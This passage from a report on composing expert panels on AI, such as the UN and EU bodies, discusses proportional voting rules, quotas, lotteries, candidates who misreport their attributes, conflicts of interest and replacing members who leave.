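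One way to fill the seat is to rerun the election with slightly larger budgets. With 0.4 units each, the five can buy a second candidate, while the seven would need 0.43 each to buy a third. Equal Shares is quick to compute and satisfies EJR. It also works with numerical scores, and *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) proves that it then satisfies a strong form of EJR+ up to one candidate.

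These rules often do more than the requirements demand. In an example from Lackner and Skowron, 100 voters fill three seats. Sixty-six of them approve a, b and c, 33 approve d, and one approves e. The 33 are just under a third of the voters, so even EJR+ allows the panel a, b and c. PAV and Phragmén both choose a, b and d.

### When quotas leave no room for JR

Many elected bodies have rules about their composition. Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron (2026), in *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots*, mention the council of World Athletics, which has gender and geographical rules, and the steering board of CoARA, a coalition to reform research assessment, which also has quotas for types of organisation.

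Such rules can conflict with JR. In the pool of eight, take the relaxed quotas used in earlier sections, which are two women, two Southerners and at most two people from industry. Twelve voters cast very narrow ballots:

- three approve only A1;
- three approve only A2;
- three approve only B1;
- three approve only C1.

Each group has exactly enough voters for one seat and accepts only one person for it. The only panel that satisfies JR is therefore A1, A2, B1 and C1. It has two women and one industry member but only one Southerner, so none of the 17 feasible panels satisfies JR.

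Even a single diversity goal can make choosing a panel computationally hard. *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2021) considers panels that must satisfy justified representation (JR) and be split as evenly as possible between men and women. Finding a JR panel with at least one person of each gender is easy, but finding the one closest to an even split is NP-hard, and so is finding one close to the best achievable split.

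Most elections are much easier than the worst case, because a few members are usually enough to satisfy JR. To find them, selectors can add the candidate approved by the most voters who have no approved candidate on the panel yet. They repeat this until no remaining candidate has at least n/k such voters. Each addition satisfies at least n/k new voters, so the procedure never needs more than k seats. In experiments, it usually needed fewer than half of the seats, and selectors could use the rest to balance men and women.

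Elkind and colleagues also explain why, using a model in which each voter approves each candidate independently with probability p. With many voters, any s candidates are almost certain to satisfy JR when p × (1 − p)^s is below 1/k. For a panel of 40 (k = 40), 15 candidates are enough whatever p is, which leaves 25 seats for meeting quotas.

Real nominators don't approve people at random, and governments tend to vote in blocs. The twelve voters above are the extreme case, in which separate blocs, each approving only one person, determine the whole panel. Broader ballots would remove the conflict. If A2's three supporters had also approved D1, the panel A1, B1, C1 and D1 would satisfy JR and all the quotas. Organisers could ask voters to approve several people of different kinds, much as the International Criminal Court requires its states to do.

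### Weaker promises that quotas can keep

Another repair is to change what a group can claim. Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron (2023), in *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making*, start from the reason for refusing a group its seats, which is that those seats may shut out people whom other voters want. Let T be any *partial panel*, meaning a set of people whom some feasible panel includes. Under their *Base EJR*, a group G deserves ℓ seats if, for every T, at least one of two conditions holds:

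1. The group can add ℓ people whom all its voters approve, and the result is still a partial panel.
2. The group's claim is stronger than the claim to T, relative to size: |G|/n > ℓ/(|T| + ℓ).

Under Base EJR, every group that deserves ℓ panel members must include at least one voter who approves at least ℓ of the members selected. Masařík and colleagues prove that such a panel always exists, whatever the quotas and ballots.

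In the example, each group has three of the twelve voters and wants one seat. The second condition becomes 1/4 > 1/(|T| + 1), which is true only if T has four people. Each group must therefore be able to add its candidate to every partial panel of three or fewer, and none of them can:

| Voters who approve only | Partial panel that blocks them | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, C1 | Any feasible panel with these two has one person of each type, so A2 has the only A seat |
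| A2 | A1, C1 | The same, with A1 in the A seat |
| B1 | B2, C1 | The same, with B2 in the B seat |
| C1 | A1, A2 | The only feasible panel with both is A1, A2, B1 and B2 |

None of the four groups deserves a seat, so every feasible panel satisfies Base EJR, even the panel of A1, B2, C2 and D1, which leaves nine of the twelve voters with no representative. Some feasible panel always satisfies Base EJR because the axiom can guarantee groups no seats.

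Selectors can do better by choosing the feasible panel with the highest PAV total. Five of the 17 feasible panels give nine voters someone they approve, and the one with the highest merit score is A1, A2, B1 and B2, with 330 points. It includes no one that C1's three supporters approve, but with these ballots and quotas no feasible panel can include someone every voter approves.

Mavrov, Munagala and Shen (2023), in *Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints*, propose a different version, *restrained EJR*. A group G is entitled to its share of the seats, k × |G|/n rounded down, but the other voters first choose which current members to keep, up to their own share. The group can object only if, whichever members the others keep, it could fill its seats within the quotas so that the panel includes more people approved by the whole group than any of its voters approves on the current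 panel.

Neither restrained EJR nor base EJR is always stronger than the other, as two examples from Masařík and colleagues show. In the first, a panel must have 50 men and 50 women. Half the voters approve 50 of the men, and the other half approve 50 different men. Restrained EJR allows a panel made up of all 50 men approved by one half and 50 women nobody voted for. Base EJR guarantees each half at least 25 of the men it approved.

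In the second example, the panel has 20 seats and may include at most 14 people from each of two categories. Half the voters approve ten people from the first category. The others approve three people from the first and ten from the second. Restrained EJR guarantees the first half all ten of its candidates, but Base EJR guarantees only seven, although the panel has room for all ten. Masařík and colleagues combine the two into a stronger definition, but nobody knows whether a panel that satisfies it always exists.

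Mavrov and colleagues also adapt a stricter idea, the *core*. A panel is in the core if no group could use its share of the seats to choose people whom every voter in the group would prefer to the current panel. Unlike EJR, this doesn't require the group to agree on any particular candidate. With quotas, there may be no panel in the core. Suppose a panel of 100 may include at most ten of the candidates whom anyone approves, and ten equal groups of voters each approve ten candidates whom no other group approves. At least one group then gets no more than one of its favourites, although its share of ten seats would cover them all.

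Like restrained EJR, the *restrained core* fixes this by first letting the other voters keep their share of members. An exact solution may still not exist, but Mavrov and colleagues prove that there is always an approximate one, in which no group could give each of its voters e × (u + 1) approved members, where e is about 2.72 and u is the number of approved members that voter has now. This guarantee does nothing for groups seeking their first seat, because a voter with nobody on the panel could object only if the group could get at least three people whom that voter approves. It is more useful for large blocs on large panels.

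### The matroid condition

PAV and Phragmén's method keep their guarantees only when the quotas form a matroid, the same condition under which selectors can safely go down a ranked list. Masařík and colleagues prove that PAV satisfies their combined form of EJR whenever the quotas form a matroid, and that for any other quotas it fails even Base EJR in at least one election. The same is true of Phragmén's method and PJR.

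The pool of eight shows that PAV can violate Base EJR. Suppose that five of seven voters approve A1 and A2 and the other two approve C1 and D1. Under Base EJR, the first group is entitled to two seats because 5/7 is more than 2/3, so the panel must be A1, A2, B1 and B2. Its PAV total is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5. The panel A1, B1, C1 and D1 scores 5 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 8, so PAV ranks it higher. Switching to this panel removes A2 and B2, but B2 had no supporters, so the larger group loses one representative while the smaller group gains two. These quotas are not a matroid, since adding C1 to the first panel requires removing two people, one of type A and one of type B. In a matroid, if removing several people makes room for a newcomer, removing one of them is always enough.

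PAV's choice may not be worse here. It gives every voter at least one member they approved, while the panel that Base EJR requires leaves two of the seven with none. A panel's designers might prefer PAV's choice even though it breaks the formal requirement.

Quotas on a single attribute or on nested ones form a matroid, so the EU's nationality rules on their own would preserve the guarantees, while the UN's caps on nationality and affiliation generally would not. But the theorem implies only that the guarantees fail in some election, and caps that seldom stop anyone from being selected are unlikely to cause a failure. For quotas that overlap more, selectors can add PAV's weights to the integer linear programme and check the result for neglected groups. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends Equal Shares to quotas of any kind by delaying each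 purchase until just before the voters' next payments would break the quotas.

Voters may also rank the candidates, and Kwacz and colleagues show why the quotas should then be applied during the count rather than after it. Suppose each of forty countries nominates two people and the panel must include one from each country. A 51 per cent majority prefers the first nominee from every country, and a 49 per cent minority prefers the second. A proportional method would alternate between the two groups' choices, listing the first country's first and second nominees, then the second country's, and so on. If selectors go down this list and skip anyone whose country already has a seat, the majority gets all forty seats. Kwacz and colleagues propose a rule that considers the ballots and the quotas together at every step. It too is guaranteed to be proportional only if the quotas form a matroid.

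### Combining a vote with a lottery

Selectors could also use ballots to set each candidate's chance in a lottery. Ideally, the chances would be in the core on average and every panel that might be drawn would satisfy JR. Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections*, report that these two conditions can't always be met together, even with approval ballots. They prove that both can be met if the candidates fall along a line and each voter approves an unbroken stretch of it. For an AI panel, the line might run from those least worried about catastrophic risk to those most worried.

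The draw lays the candidates' chances of selection end to end along the line, for a total length of k. The organisers pick a random starting point between 0 and 1, then select the candidate at that point and at every whole unit after it. Any group of neighbouring candidates then gets its expected number of seats, rounded up or down. With the eight candidates in the order of their table and a chance of 1/2 each, the draw selects either A1, B1, C1 and D1 or A2, B2, C2 and D2. The method depends on experts' views fitting on one scale, which seems optimistic for a field that covers bias, cybersecurity and loss of control.

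### Voting on traits, or against people

A government might care less about which individuals sit on a panel than about whether someone on it understands farming or speaks Arabic. In Kagita, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2019), in *Committee Selection using Attribute Approvals*, voters approve attribute values instead of people. The paper defines two versions of JR for such ballots, both for groups of at least n/k voters who all approve some value, such as "Southern":

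- *Simple* JR requires only that someone in the group approves some value that a panel member has, on any attribute.
- *Compound* JR requires the match to be on the same attribute, so if the group agrees on a region, someone in it must approve the region of a panel member.

Kagita and colleagues show that PAV and other standard rules can fail even the simple version, though a greedy procedure always satisfies it. With three or more seats, the compound version may be impossible to satisfy, and deciding whether it can be satisfied is NP-complete. The simple version is very weak. If a hundred states agree only on wanting Southerners, and one of them also ticks "university", choosing a single professor from the North satisfies it. But ballots on traits may suit the UN, because states could vote on which fields and regions deserve reserved seats and leave the choice of individuals to others. Kagita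 and colleagues also expect such ballots to be harder to manipulate, since many candidates share each trait.

Ukraine wanted to vote against one person. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies ballots that allow this. The usual method, which subtracts objections from approvals, can still leave a large minority unrepresented. In the paper's example, 100 voters fill ten seats. Sixty of them approve 17 candidates, and the other 40 object to seven of these and approve ten different people. The majority's other ten candidates win all the seats, so the minority blocks the people it objected to but elects nobody.

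Two ways to treat objections have been proposed. One counts a successful block as part of what a group gets out of the election, so blocking uses up influence. The other treats the right to be represented separately, and requires supporters to use more of their influence to elect a candidate when other voters object. Under the second approach, one objection among 193 states would barely raise the influence a candidate's supporters need. That seems right for political dislike, but it would be a poor way to settle Ukraine's complaint, which alleged a conflict of interest, because whether a conflict exists is a question of fact.

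### Room for different views

PJR and EJR give larger groups more seats. Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, argue that this is wrong when the aim is diversity, since a panel learns little from a second member of the same group. The usual measure of diversity, the Chamberlin–Courant score, is the share of voters who approve at least one member. In Lackner and Skowron's example with 100 voters, the committee of a, d and e gets the highest possible score because every voter approves at least one of them. But e has only one supporter, so one voter decides a third of the committee, which on a scientific panel could give a seat to a crank.

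Chingoma and colleagues avoid this by counting groups instead of individuals, and only groups large enough for a seat. They compare several ways of strengthening JR:

- *Strong JR*: the panel includes someone whom every voter in the group approves.
- *Semi-strong JR*: every voter in the group approves somebody on the panel, but not necessarily the same person.
- *Distinctive Representation*, their new requirement: panel members must represent cohesive groups uniquely, to capture the opinions that set each group apart.

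Sometimes no panel can satisfy strong or semi-strong JR, because groups can overlap and more candidates can have a claim to a seat than there are seats. In experiments, though, a panel that satisfied semi-strong JR often existed. Distinctive Representation is hard to optimise, but a version that looks only for local improvements is quick to compute and did well on several measures of diversity.

### Similarity instead of ballots

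Selectors can represent groups without a vote if they can measure how alike people are. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) places everyone in a space where distance reflects differences in traits such as gender, age and education. It measures how poorly a panel represents someone by their distance from the q-th closest panel member. If q is 2, for example, people want at least two members who resemble them. A panel is in the core if no group could use its share of the seats to choose people who would reduce this distance for everyone in the group.

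Their algorithm, FairGreedyCapture, draws a circle around each of the n people in the pool and widens all the circles at the same speed. When a circle contains n/k people who don't yet belong to a group, the algorithm makes them a group and reserves a seat for it. It then draws the panel so that every group gets its seat and everyone has the same chance of selection, k/n. For every value of q, no group of people in the pool could use its share of the seats to cut all its members' costs to less than a sixth. No method that gives everyone an equal chance can guarantee a factor better than two.

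In the pool of eight, let the distance between two candidates be the number of traits (gender, region and employer) on which they differ. Two people of the same type are at distance 0, and two people of different types are at distance 2. The circles immediately capture the four pairs, so the algorithm draws one person of each type. Every panel then has two women, two Southerners and two people from industry, without any quotas. A plain lottery would miss at least one type 77 per cent of the time.

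The result is this neat only because the pool already has the balance that the quotas require. The method makes the panel resemble the pool, but the UN wants a panel that looks very different from the field. If 25 of 2,600 applicants were African, they would be far short of the 65 needed for a seat. Selectors must also decide how to measure distance, for example whether a Kenyan lawyer is closer to a Kenyan engineer or a Danish lawyer. That choice is as political as a quota and harder for diplomats to see. The method would be more useful for balancing fields and schools of thought within each region's seats.

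### Who should vote

Who votes affects the panel more than which voting rule is used. If the UN's 193 member states elected a panel of forty under a proportional rule, there would be about 4.8 states per seat, so any five that agreed on a candidate would be entitled to a seat. The bloc of 134 developing countries could claim 27 seats by voting together. That is far more than it would get if seats were allocated in proportion to published research, but far fewer than the forty it could take if seats went to the candidates with the most votes.

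Voting by states could also produce a regional balance without regional quotas. If the states in each regional group all approved the same long list, EJR would guarantee Africa 11 seats (it has 8 on the actual panel), Asia-Pacific 11 (10), Latin America and the Caribbean 6 (4), Western Europe and Others 6 (15), and Eastern Europe 4 (3). But if every state approved only its own nationals, no five states would agree on anyone and JR would guarantee nothing. Regional groups would therefore benefit more from these guarantees than scattered states with a shared concern, because they are better at coordinating their votes.

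Applicants know more than foreign ministries about who is competent. If 2,600 of them voted, any 65 voting together could secure a seat. If they were spread across regions like the experts in the Delphi study described earlier, about 1,120 would be North American, enough for 17 seats, while the 25 Africans would not be guaranteed any. Voting by applicants would therefore reproduce the imbalance that the quotas are meant to correct. Under an open call, a large company or university could also secure a seat by persuading 65 of its staff to apply and vote together.

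National academies can judge competence and are harder to flood, but many would probably favour their own members, and some countries have no academy with much expertise in AI.

Quotas are still needed, whoever votes. Relia (2021), in *DiRe Committee*, distinguishes having a woman on a panel from having someone women voters prefer, who may not be a woman. Similarly, African states might prefer a Brazilian who works on tropical farming to an African professor in New Jersey. A quota for African members and a guarantee for African voters therefore cannot replace each other. Relia's model includes both, and its algorithm found the winning panel in under two minutes on every real dataset tested.

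A deeper objection to voting is that the UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and their job is to report what the evidence shows. If 60 per cent of experts hold some view, giving its supporters 60 per cent of the seats doesn't make the report more accurate. Members elected by a bloc may also act as its delegates. Few voters could read more than a small fraction of 2,600 CVs, so many approvals would go to well-known candidates.

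The best argument for voting is that assessors can all make the same mistake. Three UN bodies might agree that a school of thought is marginal when a tenth of the qualified applicants belong to it. Justified representation (JR) would give such a group a seat without anyone having to decide how much weight its arguments deserve. That makes it a better fit than proportional (PJR) or extended (EJR) justified representation for a panel that writes reports. The two stronger requirements make more sense for a panel that decides by majority vote, because the number of seats a group holds then matters too.

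For a panel like the UN's, the safest voters would be applicants who have passed a competence assessment, because that requirement makes the electorate harder to pack. The Secretary-General could still choose the panel by score within the quotas, then use the ballots to look for large groups of qualified experts with no member on the panel. If he found such a group, he could replace a member or explain publicly why the quotas left no room. States could vote earlier, on the quotas and the fields of expertise, which they have a better claim to decide.

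## Preventing misreporting and conflicts of interest, and replacing members who leave

Choosing members by score, lottery or vote depends on a table of candidates' attributes, and the candidates fill in most of it themselves. Quotas give some of them a reason to misreport their attributes. Even an accurate table doesn't show who depends on a company or a government, and one resignation can leave a balanced panel unbalanced.

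### What a false answer can gain

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with numbers from a real assembly. A climate panel of ten must have eight people who are more concerned about climate change and two who are less concerned. People who care less seldom volunteer, so the pool of 100 has 96 concerned people and four less concerned ones. A concerned volunteer who answers honestly has about an 8 per cent chance of a seat (8 in 96). If she claims to be less concerned, which nobody can check, she becomes one of five people competing for two seats, and her chance rises to 40 per cent.

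The paper measures the damage that a group of people can do by misreporting in three ways:

- *Internal manipulability* is the most they can raise the chance of one of their own number. The volunteer gains about 32 percentage points.
- *External manipulability* is the most they can lower an outsider's chance. The four honest people who are less concerned each drop from 50 to 40 per cent.
- *Composition manipulability* is the number of seats they can shift between groups on average. Concerned people end up with 8.4 seats instead of 8.

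No selection method can remove the incentive to misreport altogether. Quotas usually force unequal chances, so people with low chances gain by claiming to belong to a group with higher ones. Suppose the UN drew the panel's forty members by lot from 2,600 applicants, 25 of them African, and reserved eight seats for Africans. Each African applicant would have a 32 per cent chance and everyone else about 1.2 per cent.

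Selection by score has the same weakness. With a quota of two Southerners, the best panel from the eight invented candidates is A1, A2, B1 and B2, with 330 points. If C1, a Northern man with 85 points, is wrongly counted as a Southerner, he takes B2's seat. The total rises to 345, so the panel looks better, but it has only one Southerner.

### How much each lottery limits the gain

LEXIMIN, the lottery that makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, is unusually easy to exploit because it doesn't limit how high anyone's chance can be. Suppose a panel of 20 must have exactly ten Southerners and exactly ten academics. The pool of 2,000 has 500 Northerners from industry, 500 Southern academics and 1,000 Northern academics. A Northern academic can be selected only if a Southerner from industry is too. The pool has no Southerners from industry, so the Northern academics have no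 chance.

One of them now falsely reports that she is a Southerner from industry. The pool then has the same structure as the earlier one with a single Southern man, so LEXIMIN puts her on every panel. The table shows how her chance changes if the pool is ten times as large:

| Method | Her chance, pool of 2,000 | Her chance, pool of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 100% | 100% |
| Goldilocks | 32% | 10% |
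| MAXENTROPY | 29% | 4% |
| MINIMAX | 2% | 0.2% |

Flanigan and colleagues prove that such pools exist at any size, and that in them a group of misreporters smaller than half the panel can all win seats. They also prove that no selection method can make the possible gain from misreporting shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the size of the pool. Minimising the highest chance of selection achieves that rate, but often leaves some people with no chance at all.

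Goldilocks, which limits both high and low chances, is a compromise here too. Baharav and Flanigan prove that when c people misreport together under Goldilocks, none can gain more than a constant multiple of √c/n, whereas under LEXIMIN the gain can be proportional to c/n. If a tenth of the pool lied, the possible gain under LEXIMIN would not shrink as the pool grew.

This guarantee has two conditions. First, every honest candidate must be able to sit on at least one feasible panel. The Northern academics above cannot, which is why the liar's chance under Goldilocks falls only from 32 to 10 per cent when the pool grows tenfold. Second, the size of every set of candidates with identical attributes must exceed the panel size k by at least the number of liars. If the smallest set is barely large enough, a different limit applies, which is roughly 1 divided by the number of people left in that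 set after the liars leave it.

For MAXENTROPY, which gives every feasible panel an equal chance, de Azevedo and Gölz instead require a "rich" pool. In such a pool, selectors could fill the whole panel using only common types of candidate, each making up at least a fixed share of the pool plus k people, though other types may be rare. The possible gain then shrinks in proportion to k/n, the best achievable rate.

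Their example of a pool that isn't rich shows why they need the condition. A panel must have one rural member and k − 1 urban ones, and the pool has only k urban people. For a panel of forty, each urban person has a 39 in 40 chance of being selected. If the pool has many rural people, each has almost no chance, but one of them could raise it to 39 in 41 by claiming to be urban. Any method that treats identical people alike has this problem.

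The theorem describes the trend as pools grow, but the upper bound it gives is far too high to be useful. In the example with the Northern academics, which does meet the theorem's condition, the bound drops below 100 per cent only when the pool passes about 20 trillion people. The computed chance of 29 per cent is much more informative.

Neither guarantee covers a panel with the UN's rules. Since no more than two members may share a nationality or an institution, a rich pool would need at least twenty sets of applicants, each with more than forty people of the same nationality, institution and gender. Goldilocks's condition is stricter because it applies to every set. A secretariat would have to measure the risk on its own pool by changing one candidate's answers at a time and rerunning the lottery.

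Baharav and Flanigan ran a similar test on real assembly pools. Their imaginary liar claimed the most under-represented value of every attribute, which requires only a rough idea of who volunteers. In two of the pools they discuss, this person gained far less under Goldilocks than under a simpler version of LEXIMIN. When they doubled a pool by copying everyone in it, the gain fell under Goldilocks but not under the simpler LEXIMIN. Organisers also told them that people who misreport usually act alone, claim to belong to more marginalised groups, and choose traits that are hard to check.

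### Passports, honorary posts and new jobs

Most attributes of experts, such as nationality and employer, are easier to check than opinions because there are records of them. The greater danger is that vague rules will let candidates gain an advantage without lying.

The United Nations lists its panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, under the Philippines, but she is also a US citizen, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. Two other members are listed as Americans, so the panel would exceed its cap if every nationality counted. Nothing suggests that Ressa hid her second nationality. The resolution has no rule for dual nationals, so it is unclear whether the panel obeys the cap.

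Applicants have an incentive to claim a scarce attribute when there is a floor for it, and to leave out a common one when there is a cap. A floor for civil society makes an unpaid seat on a charity's board valuable, and a floor for institutions in developing countries does the same for a visiting professorship at one, which a university can grant in a week. Under the UN's affiliation cap, a third applicant from the same university would have a better chance by listing a research institute as their main employer.

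Applicants also change jobs while they wait for a decision, and the EU took more than eight months after applications closed to announce its panel. The European Commission requires experts to update their declarations of interest before appointment and whenever their circumstances change, but its regulation does not specify the date on which an expert's nationality is determined.

A few rules, published before the call opens, would close most of these gaps. Applicants would list every nationality and every post, paid or unpaid, with starting dates. Only nationalities and posts held before the call opened would count towards a floor, and honorary posts would not count at all. Every nationality and paid post would count towards a cap. This would be harsh on a few people, perhaps including Ressa, but they would know the rules before applying.

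The secretariat could ask for documents only from the people it provisionally selected and their possible replacements, before announcing any names, instead of checking all 2,600 files. It could also use software to find candidates whose chances depend heavily on a single answer and check those answers first. Experts have more to lose from misreporting than anonymous volunteers do, since colleagues will read the list and notice a false affiliation. Selectors should be reluctant to set quotas on attributes they can't check, such as a candidate's general view of AI risk.

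### Why quotas don't make a panel independent

The UN's affiliation cap limits how many members can share an employer. A panel of forty people from forty different AI companies would satisfy it, as would forty professors whose laboratories all had the same corporate sponsor. A conflict of interest, however, depends on who pays or influences a member and on what the panel is discussing. For example, a researcher with shares in a chip maker may be neutral about AI in hospitals.

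Diversity can offset some conflicts of interest. Members with ties to rival governments may catch one another's bias, and their opposing biases may cancel out. But company employees from five continents may all prefer light regulation, and quotas on nationality or gender would not reveal this shared bias.

The two bodies handle conflicts of interest differently. The UN told applicants to disclose them but did not bar company staff, so its panel includes four members who work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. According to Citizen Portal, a UN official told reporters that the panel would work with private laboratories while applying the conflict-of-interest safeguards that the resolution requires.

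The European Commission's regulation bars panel members from being employed by an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during their term. They must also declare any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close family. The secretariat publishes these declarations, and the AI Office can dismiss members who break the rules. The Commission considers conflicts again when assigning a task, so a member may be fit for the panel but not for a particular task.

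If the UN had applied the EU's ban, it would have lost at least those four members. Company researchers know how the leading systems are built, and outsiders often don't. The EU panel can get this knowledge another way. If a third of its members support a request, the AI Office can have the Commission demand information from a provider of general-purpose models. The UN panel has no such power over companies, so it has a stronger reason than the EU panel to include their staff. This is an argument for admitting a few of them under a cap, with published declarations, and for keeping them from drafting passages about their employers' products.

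The EU's ban doesn't cover former employees, shareholders, or professors whose university takes a company's money, although they may have to declare these ties. Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a broader rule for the UN panel, limiting it to experts with no current ties to industry or government. That rule would also have excluded many people in countries where the state employs most scientists.

The UN resolution left the details for later. According to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles and never specified how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. On the day of the appointments, Britain's delegate urged the new members to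 agree on working methods among themselves and publish them.

### Two complaints about the UN panel

After the General Assembly had voted to appoint all forty members, Ukraine's delegate complained of a possible conflict of interest. He said the expert nominated by Russia had close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank". The United Nations summary of the meeting records no reply from the Secretary-General's staff. Ukraine had nevertheless joined the EU and other countries in a statement, delivered by Cyprus, that welcomed the panel.

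Under the EU's ban, the complaint would depend largely on whether the bank provides AI systems, which can be checked. A ban on government ties would have made the nominee ineligible. The UN only required disclosure and had no public step for judging what was disclosed, so the Assembly could neither uphold nor dismiss the complaint.

The other complaint came from the British outlet Byline Times, which published an investigation by Ahmed on 25 September 2026. Ahmed reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but Byline Times appears to be the only source for that acknowledgement. The word could refer to ties that members declared when applying, as the call required, or to ties the UN first learned of from a journalist. The investigation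 is a good reason to ask for the members' declarations, but it doesn't show that any finding was biased.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* makes a separate criticism that anyone can check against the panel's own report. The report names the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts. It also does not explain how the panel manages donors' influence or members' interests. These omissions support the general complaint about secrecy but do not confirm what Ahmed says the UN admitted.

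The EU's ban would not have prevented the kind of tie that Ahmed describes, because a donor that finances an AI company is not itself an AI provider. A member with a grant from such a donor would have to declare it if it might reasonably appear compromising, but could remain a member. For indirect funding, publishing declarations is probably more useful than a ban, since almost every large foundation with an interest in technology has invested in AI.

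### Replacing a member who leaves

Suppose the panel chosen from the eight invented candidates is A1, B1, C1 and D1, under rules that require exactly two women, exactly two Southerners and at most two people from industry. C1, a Northern man from industry, then resigns. Two of the remaining three members are women and two are Southerners, so the replacement must be a Northern man, and C2 is the only one left. A2 has a higher merit score than C2, 90 against 80, but would be a third woman. B2 would be a third Southerner, and D2 would be both.

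If C2 is no longer available, no single appointment meets the quotas, and the selectors must break a quota or ask a sitting member to leave. On the day they appoint a panel, they can check who could replace each member without breaking a quota, and start recruiting wherever they find only one person or none.

Replacing members is harder for citizens' assemblies, because people often drop out on the first day, too late to recruit anyone. Organisers therefore choose alternates beforehand. Some pick a whole second panel, while others add extra people from groups they expect to have more dropouts. *Alternates, Assemble!* (2025) uses dropout data from 25 assemblies, 22 in Canada and three in the United States, instead of organisers' guesses. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with the least education or less secure housing dropped out more often.

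The method uses such records to estimate each member's probability of leaving. It then simulates many possible sets of departures and uses an integer linear programme to find the alternates who best repair the quotas on average. In tests on real assemblies, it kept panels closer to their quotas than methods modelled on current practice, and needed fewer alternates. The researchers tried two ways to score a repaired panel. The first checks only whether the panel meets every quota, and small errors in the predicted probabilities can lead to very poor choices of alternates. The second adds up how far the panel is from each quota, and such errors affect its choices much less.

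The small panel shows how much the predictions matter. Suppose the selectors can keep only two alternates, and members leave independently. In one case, each industry member has a 30 per cent chance of leaving and each academic 10 per cent. In the other case, these figures are reversed. The table gives the probability that the alternates can restore a full panel within the quotas:

| Alternates | Industry members leave more often | Academics leave more often |
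|---|---|---|
| A2 and B2 (both academics) | 56% | 81% |
| C2 and D2 (both from industry) | 81% | 49% |
| One academic and one from industry | 63% | 63% |

Selectors who trust a prediction that industry members will leave should choose C2 and D2. If the prediction is backwards, that choice will fail about half the time. A mixed pair is not the best choice in either case, but its worst result is better than the worst result of any other pair.

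In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) choose a panel that should still be balanced after people leave, instead of adding alternates later. They model the selection as a game against an opponent who picks the most damaging pattern of departures within a set distance of the predictions. The departures can be linked, as when bad weather keeps a whole district at home, whereas the earlier method assumes that each person decides independently. Organisers can also set a minimum and maximum selection probability for everyone. The earlier method has no such limits and often makes some people certain to be chosen.

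In tests on real data, guarding against a much stronger opponent than the real one usually gave worse results than guarding too little. As the allowed range of selection probabilities narrowed, the panel's expected distance from its quotas grew at a roughly steady rate. Organisers with decent predictions should therefore add only a modest safety margin.

AI panels lack the data that either method needs. Nobody has published dropout rates for expert panels, and records from citizens' assemblies are a poor guide to how often professors with three-year terms will leave. Departures are also likely to be linked. Under the EU's ban, a member who takes a job with an AI provider can no longer serve, and companies are most likely to recruit the people who understand the newest models. A government in a dispute with the UN might press several of its nationals to resign at once. But AI panels work for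 years rather than a few weekends, so they can usually wait to see who leaves before choosing a replacement.

The EU's arrangements suit that slower pace. Applicants who met the criteria but were not appointed go on a reserve list for the panel's two-year term. When a member leaves, the Commission appoints someone from the list for the rest of the term, or opens a new call if necessary. It must "aim to ensure" continuity of expertise, geographic representation and gender balance. This requirement is weaker than the rules for the original panel, and the regulation doesn't say whether a country that loses its only member is entitled to another.

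This could happen soon, because sixteen of the thirty countries have exactly one member. The reserve list may include no one from the smallest of these. The four-fifths rule also lets the Commission replace only one member from the thirty countries with someone from elsewhere.

The regulation doesn't require the Commission to rank the reserve list or publish it. Anyone on the list with the right nationality and expertise could therefore lobby for a vacancy, and outsiders could not tell whether the Commission had passed over a better candidate. The Commission could avoid this by fixing the order in advance, by score or by lot, and giving each vacancy to the first person whose appointment would restore the quotas and who still has no disqualifying conflict of interest.

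At the UN, filling a vacant seat would presumably require a new recommendation from the Secretary-General and another decision by the Assembly. If the Assembly approved a reserve list along with the original forty members, it would not need to hold a separate vote on one named person, which governments could easily turn into a contest over that person's country.

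## Judging the result: quotas, quality and representation in real bodies

Nobody has run an experiment on quotas for an expert panel like the UN's AI panel, so the evidence on whether they are worth having comes from party lists, promotion committees, a constitutional convention and the UN's climate panel. Researchers have measured whether balancing rules changed who got the seats, whether the members were any less able, and whether the new members changed what the body decided or how the public received it. A quota can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

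### Whether the seats change hands

Sweden's Social Democratic Party at first only recommended that women make up 40 per cent of its candidates in the 1988 local elections and 50 per cent in 1991, and women's share of its councillors hardly moved. In 1993, after a network of professional women threatened to found a feminist party, the national board ordered all 290 local branches to alternate men and women throughout their candidate lists. At the 1994 election, women's average share of the party's seats rose by about ten percentage points. In *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man* (2017), Besley, Folke and colleagues found no visible jump in two other large parties that only recommended balance.

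The national party made the recommendations, but local leaders drew up the lists. At the UN, the Secretary-General was responsible for both seeking gender balance and choosing the names, and he selected 19 women out of 40 without a set figure to meet. Soft targets may be more likely to work when the people who accept them also control the selection.

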